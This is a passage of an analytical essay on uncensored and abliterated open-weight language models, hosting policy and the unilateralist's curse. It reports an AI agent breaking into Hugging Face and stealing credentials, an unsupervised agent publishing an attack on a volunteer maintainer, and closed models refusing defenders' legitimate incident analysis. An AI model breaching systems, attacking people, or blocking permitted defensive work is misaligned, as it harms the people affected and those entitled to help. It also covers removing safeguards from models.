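The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less worried. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model in the month or more since Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models to find unknown flaws and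 to run long scams in which the model gains victims' trust and persuades them to hand over their savings. But he argues that the debate should move beyond trying to keep the best models away from attackers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known argument for open weights in 2026 came from a cyberattack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, letting the intruder run code on a company machine. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the public models.

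An autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks, such as writing code or phishing emails. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the disclosure caused a stir in the AI world and that experts had long warned about such agents. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had driven the agent, even though it had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had broken in by accident during a test.

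Hugging Face's security staff wanted a language model to reconstruct what had happened from the log. They first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on these closed models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, on the company's own computers. With its help they did in hours what would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials recorded in the log never left the company's systems.

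Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of open models, welcomed the example. In *When guardrails go wrong*, he argues that open models make cyber defence easier and that openness makes technology safer by letting more people examine it. He accuses the companies behind closed models of exaggerating the danger to hold back cheaper competitors. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

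The narrower reading fits the facts better. The staff used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, with its safety training intact. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed, so it was probably more permissive than Claude, but it was not an uncensored model in the hobbyists' sense. Running the model locally kept the credentials in-house, and any sufficiently capable open-weight model would have allowed this.

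The incident supports a more conditional argument for uncensoring models. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to be as cautious as Claude, the investigators would have needed a way around its refusals, which an uncensored version could have provided. Stronger safeguards on open-weight models may therefore increase legitimate demand for uncensored versions, unless those safeguards become better at recognising defenders.

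The defenders also could not easily have solved the problem by explaining themselves, because an attacker can tell the same story. A company that runs a closed model can check a customer's identity in advance and relax the safeguards for that customer, but this takes time that a firm under attack may not have. One reader of the disclosure doubted that the big AI companies would help small businesses, and asked whether a model small enough for modest hardware would be good enough for this work. Another replied that four compact AI computers could run GLM-5.2.

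### Security work and research

Anthropic itself supplies a model with some safeguards removed. Baptista and Chen describe its Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions, available only to organisations the company has vetted. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used the earlier Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. So the companies that worry most about uncensored models accept that security work sometimes requires a model that does not refuse, but they disagree with hobbyists about who should have one.

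A model that refuses to write exploits is of limited use to security testers. Schwartz, whose company took part in the Financial Times test, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and advance cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, said that police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Both men also warned about the models' dangers in the same NPR report.

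Researchers such as Arditi and Sokhansanj need altered models too. Without work like theirs, developers and governments would have to rely on each company's own claims about how strong its safeguards are.

Many of these people could manage with restricted access, but not all. A government laboratory can apply to Anthropic or alter a model itself. An independent researcher may not pass a company's vetting, and a volunteer who maintains a small software project may never hear of the programme. Public uncensored models are immediately available to both, but also to people whom vetting would rightly reject. During the GPT-4chan dispute, Lauren Oakden-Rayner proposed a middle option, which was to make people register and describe their project before downloading. This would inconvenience researchers slightly and give the host a record of who downloaded the model, although applicants could lie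 and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

Developers can also try to make removal less useful by filtering dangerous material from the training data, since abliteration stops a model from refusing but cannot supply knowledge it never had. OpenAI did this for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. NPR mentions early research in which such filtering reduced harmful answers about biological weapons. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times he doubts that filtering is a complete solution, because a model that has learned nothing about a danger may be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it for harm. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but leaving out the knowledge needed to attack software would remove much of what the model needs to write and repair it.

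### What Hugging Face forbids and what it hosts

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. The company's content policy does not ban them as a class, but it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that merely never refuses can do all of these things, but its maker can fairly say that it was not designed for them, so a model's description may matter more under this policy than its abilities.

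In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of a newer Kimi model. Stokel-Walker also found models from other accounts that seemed to break the rule just as clearly. The makers of one said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

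According to Lin and colleagues, the company does not search for such models before people publish them and acts only on user reports. That could explain the inconsistency without any deliberate choice, since users may have reported one model and not the rest. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, where the company's policy does not apply.

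Enforcement is also a problem, even where the rules are clear. Hugging Face explicitly forbids sexual content made without the consent of those shown, and any sexual content involving minors. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of image models on the site that were plainly made for generating pornographic pictures of female celebrities, had explicit file names and were easy to find. The company removed some of the tools after press investigations. Six months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there, and most of the accounts it had identified earlier were still open. In July 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers had found that most of the models they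 investigated would produce such images.

These are image generators, and most of their makers were not removing a language model's refusals. But the same Hugging Face policy covers both kinds of model. If Hugging Face struggles to enforce a rule that hardly anyone disputes, against files whose purpose is openly stated, a stricter rule on uncensored language models would probably be harder to enforce.

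Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He acknowledged that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but saw offering the finished result to everyone as different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Weidmann rejects the idea that an altered model is made for crime, for reasons he has also given in defending Heretic. Critics and defenders are partly talking about different people, since Woodward is concerned about criminals who would not bother to alter a model themselves, while Weidmann is concerned about ordinary users who would lose access if hosts banned all altered models.

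Stokel-Walker thinks the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question more pressing. A large company with government customers may tolerate less controversy than Hugging Face did as a start-up, though Nvidia also profits when people run models on their own hardware.

GitHub, which hosts Heretic, has a clearer rule. It told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports active attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and on balance helps the security community. Heretic is not malware, so it falls within this rule. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it would not publish a model it judged to pose a catastrophic risk unless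 it found adequate safeguards. In both accounts, the main decision comes before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Neither account covers what a developer should do about models that are already public.

### Lawmakers and existing law

In late April 2026 NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who attended, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market", and that people could use it to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people get these models and the tools to make them, are not black markets. That makes regulation easier in one respect, because a government can give orders to two well-known companies far more easily than it can find anonymous sellers.

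Existing law deals mainly with what people do with a model. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whatever software the offender uses. The law is harder to apply to the people who alter and host models. Transformer reported in December 2025 that sharing sexual images of people without their consent was illegal in both the United States and Britain, and that Britain would soon make creating them illegal too. Neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that produce such images. Laws that did not explicitly ban tools with such an obvious purpose were unlikely to cover a general language model that answers every question.

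An American executive order of 2 June 2026 required government agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. Such a review does not cover hobbyists who alter a model after its release. It could still discourage a developer from publishing weights that would be dangerous without safeguards, but only if the developer agreed to take part, and Z.ai is in China.

A law against uncensored models would have to define them. A ban on any model that fails to refuse would cover base models such as Mistral's, while a ban on removing safeguards would cover Arditi's experiments. The second ban might also cover people who weaken a model's safety training by accident, which Qi and colleagues showed can happen during ordinary fine-tuning. Lawmakers could instead exempt research and target public distribution, the step Woodward objects to. They would then have to decide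 whether a redistributor's automated system counts as a publisher, and what a host must do once someone reports a model.

Private companies have sometimes acted where the law did not. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people because payment processors pressured it. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

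## How well the unilateralist's curse explains these cases

The table compares eight of the episodes. The motives are the ones people gave, which may not be the only ones they had.

| Person and step | Stated motive | Whom they consulted | Could they undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, copy of GPT-2 (2019) | Curiosity and distrust of OpenAI's secrecy | The public, OpenAI and a safety researcher | Not after publishing | He kept the model private |
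| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, copy of GPT-2 (2019) | Secrecy would not stop a determined attacker | GPT-2's creators, on technical points only, without a reply | No | A full-size copy was public before OpenAI's |
| Yannic Kilcher, GPT-4chan (2022) | A prank | Hugging Face about hosting, apparently no outsider about the bots | The bots yes, the model no | Over 30,000 posts, and copies that outlived the original |
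| Eric Hartford, uncensored WizardLM (2023) | Choice, ownership and legitimate uses | Nobody he mentions | No | His later Dolphin models powered hundreds of programs |
| Anonymous maker, ChaosGPT (2023) | None given | Nobody known | Yes, apart from what people had read | Web searches and tweets |
| Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal (2024) | A copy of himself that could talk to Claude | Nobody known | The bot yes, other people's losses no | Strangers' tokens worth over $1 billion on paper |
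| Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic (2025) | Unrestricted AI for everyone, not only the powerful | Nobody known | No | A large rise in new uncensored models, partly due to Heretic |
| Anonymous operator, MJ Rathbun (2026) | A "social experiment" | Nobody known | The agent yes, the attack only in part | A published attack on a volunteer |

Leahy was the only one who discussed his plan with people likely to object, and the only one who held back. This one case cannot show that consulting others changes minds, because a person who consults others may already have doubts.

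The curse is hard to test with these cases because the table leaves out nearly everyone who considered a similar step and decided against it. People seldom announce that they have done nothing, so any list of people who acted alone will contain only those who thought the action worthwhile, whether or not they overrated it. The copies of GPT-2 are a partial exception, because OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had built one and not released a full-size model. Two students then released theirs, and the least worried people decided the outcome for everybody, as the theory of the curse predicts. But the curse also requires the step to be a bad one, and OpenAI later reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, so the students may have been right to release their copy.

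### Mistakes about a shared good, or a dispute over who decides

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an action has the same true value whoever takes it, and people go wrong by misjudging that value. The argument over GPT-2 largely fits this model. OpenAI, the students and Rowan Zellers all wanted to limit misuse, but they disagreed about how easily an attacker could build a copy and whether researchers needed GPT-2 to develop defences. Better evidence could in principle have settled both points.

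Hartford's disagreement with OpenAI is more fundamental because he denies that one set of limits is correct for everybody. In his view, there is therefore no single value to misjudge. His claim that his computer should do what he wants is not an estimate of benefits. Weidmann made a similar objection to the big AI companies' power when he spoke to NPR, and both men reject the premise that they needed anyone's consent.

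AI companies did not ask the public which requests their models should refuse, so a hobbyist who accepts those limits is deferring to another small group. But the same objection applies to Weidmann, who decided on everyone's behalf that removing refusals should take minutes. Nobody has to use Heretic, as he could point out, but people can't choose whether a scammer uses it against them.

A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argued that the curse no longer follows once people have different values or unacknowledged incentives. The strict argument fails in that case, because nobody can say that a step happens "too often" without a shared standard. But differing values also make it more likely that someone will take a step that is bad by the average person's values. Suppose people's values and errors of judgment vary independently, each with a standard deviation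 of 1. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If a step is worth −2 by the average person's values and twenty people can take it, the chance that at least one does rises from 37% with errors alone to 81%.

But many of those who act would not be mistaken by their own standards, which weakens the case for conformity. Someone who shares a group's aims can treat its restraint as a sign that they have missed something, but someone with other aims learns less from it. Hartford gives a reason to discount OpenAI's caution in particular. Refusals protect a company from legal, political and publicity trouble, so OpenAI might train its models to refuse a request even if answering would do the public no harm.

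Disputes about authority still contain predictions that can be wrong. If Weidmann overestimates the danger of leaving unrestricted models to the powerful, or how much of the demand comes from legitimate research, he will be too willing to publish, as the model describes. Hartford's case is also mixed. After setting out his four reasons, he sums up the purpose of uncensored models as "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". Science and freedom concern the common good, but "the lulz", internet slang for amusement at other people's expense, does not. Kilcher's prank and ChaosGPT's cartoonish villainy also seem to have been for amusement.

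MJ Rathbun's operator fits the model worst. The operator considered risk, but apparently only to themselves, and let the agent write to strangers with almost no supervision. In a later statement, which Shambaugh quotes on his blog, they anticipated criticism with "I'm sure the mob expects more, okay I get it." Nothing in the statement suggests that they had estimated the effects on maintainers and misjudged them.

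The operator's mistake was ordinary negligence, whereas the unilateralist's curse is meant to explain mistakes by careful people. Large numbers make negligence likely in the same way, however. If one operator in a thousand supervises an agent this badly, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 operators will. But negligence needs a different remedy. Bostrom and colleagues note that people must recognise that they are in this kind of situation before they can correct for it, and an operator who is not paying attention will not. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin to submit code, which would at least make operators look at what their agents were doing. Another reader wondered whether an agent would extort the money.

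### Conformity to whom?

The implications of the principle of conformity depend heavily on whose views count. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, three people can take a step and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. The step would pass a vote among the three but fail if everyone voted.

Leahy faced a choice of this sort in 2019. Most of the people who wrote to him wanted him to publish the model, so a vote of his readers would have favored release. The other groups that had built copies were holding back and would probably have voted against it. Leahy took the advice of AI developers and safety researchers and withheld the model. Opinion was similarly split over Kilcher, whom much of his audience defended and 360 people condemned in a signed letter.

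A hobbyist's community is a poor guide to wider opinion, because people join it partly for its views. Hartford tells his readers that anyone still reading agrees the community should build and publish uncensored models, so the friendly comments under his post are little evidence of what people who had stopped reading thought. Bostrom and colleagues expect a similar problem when people imagine a vote instead of holding one, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. They think imagining a vote still helps if the most optimistic people realise that they are unusual. Hartford and Weidmann know that the big AI companies disagree with them, and would reply that those companies should not have the deciding vote.

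Outsiders' opinions are not always better evidence, because they may not be independent. Another comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion on some topic from one guru, while the remaining 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. The minority's agreement may be worth more because its members reached it separately, while the majority is repeating one person's judgment. By this reasoning, 360 signatures on a letter that somebody else wrote represent fewer than 360 independent judgments, and the votes of Kilcher's fans likewise represent fewer independent judgments than their number suggests. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming their own views but consulting a range of views before doing anything important.

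Bostrom and colleagues also mention restricting the vote to people competent to judge the step. This would have given weight to the researchers who signed the letter against Kilcher and to Lauren Oakden-Rayner's knowledge of research ethics. But Hartford and Weidmann are competent too, and they complain that experts at a few companies already decide too much.

Heretic has changed who would vote if everyone able to remove a model's refusals had a say in whether to do it. Removing them used to require knowledge of a model's internal workings, so most of the people who could do it had wanted to learn how, and their vote would have been skewed in favour. Now anyone with a modest laptop can do it, so the voters would be close to the general public and the skew largely disappears. But nobody can organise such a vote, and a person trying to imagine the result has little to go on. American lawmakers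 reacted with alarm to a demonstration of abliterated models, but they are not a random sample of the public.

A vote would also bind only those willing to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations that can each alter the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth, because it would influence the others without giving up anything. Weidmann is in the fifth nation's position, since he is already preparing to keep Heretic available if hosting sites remove abliterated models. Excluding him from a vote might be fair, but it would not make Heretic unavailable.

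It is much clearer what conformity requires where a group already has rules. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have found that out before sending an agent there. The people whose time was at stake were few and identifiable, and they had already decided. There is no comparably small group for published models. Deferring to the law does not solve this because national laws differ, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem then arises between countries, with the most permissive one deciding the outcome. The weights of GLM-5.3, for example, came from China and were available to hobbyists everywhere.

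### "Someone else would have done it"

People who publish a model often argue that releasing it makes no difference because others have published something similar or soon will. Zellers said so about Grover in 2019, and Hartford writes that even Google knows uncensored models are inevitable.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) studies how well refusals survive attempts to remove them. Young altered ten open-weight models and released most of the altered versions. In his ethics statement, he argues that comparable models are already available, because he found that other people had published versions without refusals for nine of the ten. He had tested such versions of five models and only confirmed that they existed for the other four, so he does not claim that they work equally well.

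The tenth model was OLMo-2-32B, for which Young found no public version of this kind. He requires people to request access to his five altered versions of it, but every request is approved automatically. Applicants need an account with the host and share their contact details with him, so he has a record of who they are. He acknowledges that this "does not limit who can obtain the weights".

He withheld five other models, all altered versions of Google's Gemma 2, because Google's terms forbid getting around safety filters and might not allow anyone to redistribute the altered models. Other people's altered versions of Gemma 2 were already public, so by his main argument releasing five more would have done little harm. He put his version of OLMo behind a sign-in page because no comparable model existed, but he still released it.

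Young also says he published these particular weights because other researchers cannot rebuild them exactly, and need them to check his results and test defences against a fixed target. Those are good reasons to share the models with researchers, but they do not explain why he approves everyone who asks. With OLMo, he could have reviewed the applications himself. He kept the models' answers to harmful requests private.

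The relevant quantity is marginal risk, which is how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a framework for measuring it. The paper found that marginal risk was low in some cases, but that existing research was insufficient to establish it for misuse in general, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies disagreed partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

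AI companies use the same reasoning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with closed models and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The researchers gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little to intervene once the weights were out. Irreversibility is normally a reason for caution, but here it also makes what is already available more important, because withholding another copy cannot take back a harmful capability that is already permanently public.

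In 2026 the evidence was still thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with those alternatives. It also says that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. So hobbyists who say that a release adds no risk and critics who say that it adds a great deal are usually both guessing.

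In the theory behind the unilateralist's curse, only the first release has any effect, good or bad. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that when nobody else has acted, their inaction is a reason to doubt that acting is right. Young had that reason with OLMo, although some people may have held back from lack of interest rather than caution. With the other nine AI models, someone had already gone ahead, so under the theory Young's releases made no difference.

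Real releases are imperfect substitutes for one another. According to 10a Labs, a model is not, in practice, widely available to application developers unless someone has compressed it or copied it to other catalogues. The number of programs built on uncensored models follows the supply of these compressed or copied versions more closely than the number of originals. A redistributor who truthfully says that a model was already public may still be the person who made it usable. Heretic had a similar effect on abliteration, a method that had been public for more than a year.

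The excuse can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose that ten people could each publish a model, that the model does 100 units of harm in total however many of them publish it, and that each person gains 5 units by publishing. If they all expect the others to hold back, publishing looks like a loss of 95, so nobody does it. If they all expect someone else to publish, it looks like a gain of 5, so all ten publish and the group ends up 50 units worse off than if nobody had. Each person was still right that one more release added no harm. This is why Buck Shlegeris's argument to Leahy was about norms, which work by changing what people expect of one another. It is also why restraint in 2019 weakened so quickly once one copy was out.

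Small increases can accumulate in the same way. If each of fifteen releases raises a risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they slightly more than double the risk. Since nobody can recall the copies, every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Finally, replaceability reduces the benefits along with the harm. If a novelist can already download ten models that will write a murder scene, an eleventh helps very little. Someone who publishes a model because it was inevitable cannot also take full credit for the good it does. This objection applies only partly to Young's defence, because the benefits he claims depend on having his exact models. Most uncensored releases have no comparable purpose, although the first good one in a new size or language might.

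### Is lone action usually good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had followed their principle in the past, the world might not be better off. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among those people and, under the principle, kept quiet.

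"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that lone action has often done good. Good lone actions may be easier to remember than bad ones, especially if they were rare but spectacular. Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the public. And even if lone action has done more good than harm so far, that may be because older societies were much too deferential and the curse happened to offset this. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, which suggests that deference has weakened. Hobbyists may be even less restrained. Leahy, for example, thought copying GPT-2 was cooler because the model had a frightening reputation.

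*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which David Hornbein posted on LessWrong in April 2020, defends acting alone. Hornbein argues that many things already discourage it, including the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. He thinks a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but thinks that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm.

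His examples are Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. None of them closely resembles publishing a model's weights. Hospitals could stop requiring handwashing if they objected to it. Schindler and Tubman acted for people who wanted to be rescued, against authorities whose consent didn't matter. Petrov's decision helped prevent an irreversible step, so it resembles Leahy's more than Weidmann's.

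Ellsberg comes closer, since nobody can unpublish a document. But readers of the Pentagon Papers learned what their government had done, whereas a model's weights also give people the ability to do things. A better comparison from Bostrom and colleagues' 2016 paper is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

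Hornbein's readers argued about whether technology has changed the balance. One thought that new inventions increasingly have global effects that nobody can reverse, and another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Someone offered the printing press as an old technology that gave individuals great influence, to which the reply was that a book does nothing unless readers choose to take it up. A model also does nothing without willing users, but the people those users harm don't get to choose.

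*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) takes a position between the two sides. Armstrong accepts the original paper's argument but thinks existing institutions usually keep the problem under control. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the danger. He also thinks society benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas most people consider worthless, even though most of these ventures fail. In his view, the curse matters where no such checks exist, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

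Whether an action gets the review it needs explains the differences between the cases better than a general verdict for or against acting alone. When MJ Rathbun submitted code, matplotlib's reviewers caught it. No one reviewed the agent's blog post before it appeared. Gokaslan and Cohen also acted on their own when they shared OpenWebText, a collection of training text, but it needed little review because its likely uses were ordinary research. An altered model that can write working cyberattacks needs much more review, yet hosting sites mostly respond to complaints after publication, when copies already exist.

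Armstrong's advice on size needs revising, however, because even someone working alone can release downloadable weights that no government can withdraw. He thought large technology companies had most reason to worry about the curse, because a popular product from one of them can reach so many people that regulators may be unable to withdraw it. He thought smaller companies could worry less because governments could stop them more easily. His reasoning still holds for a hobbyist's agent running on one computer.
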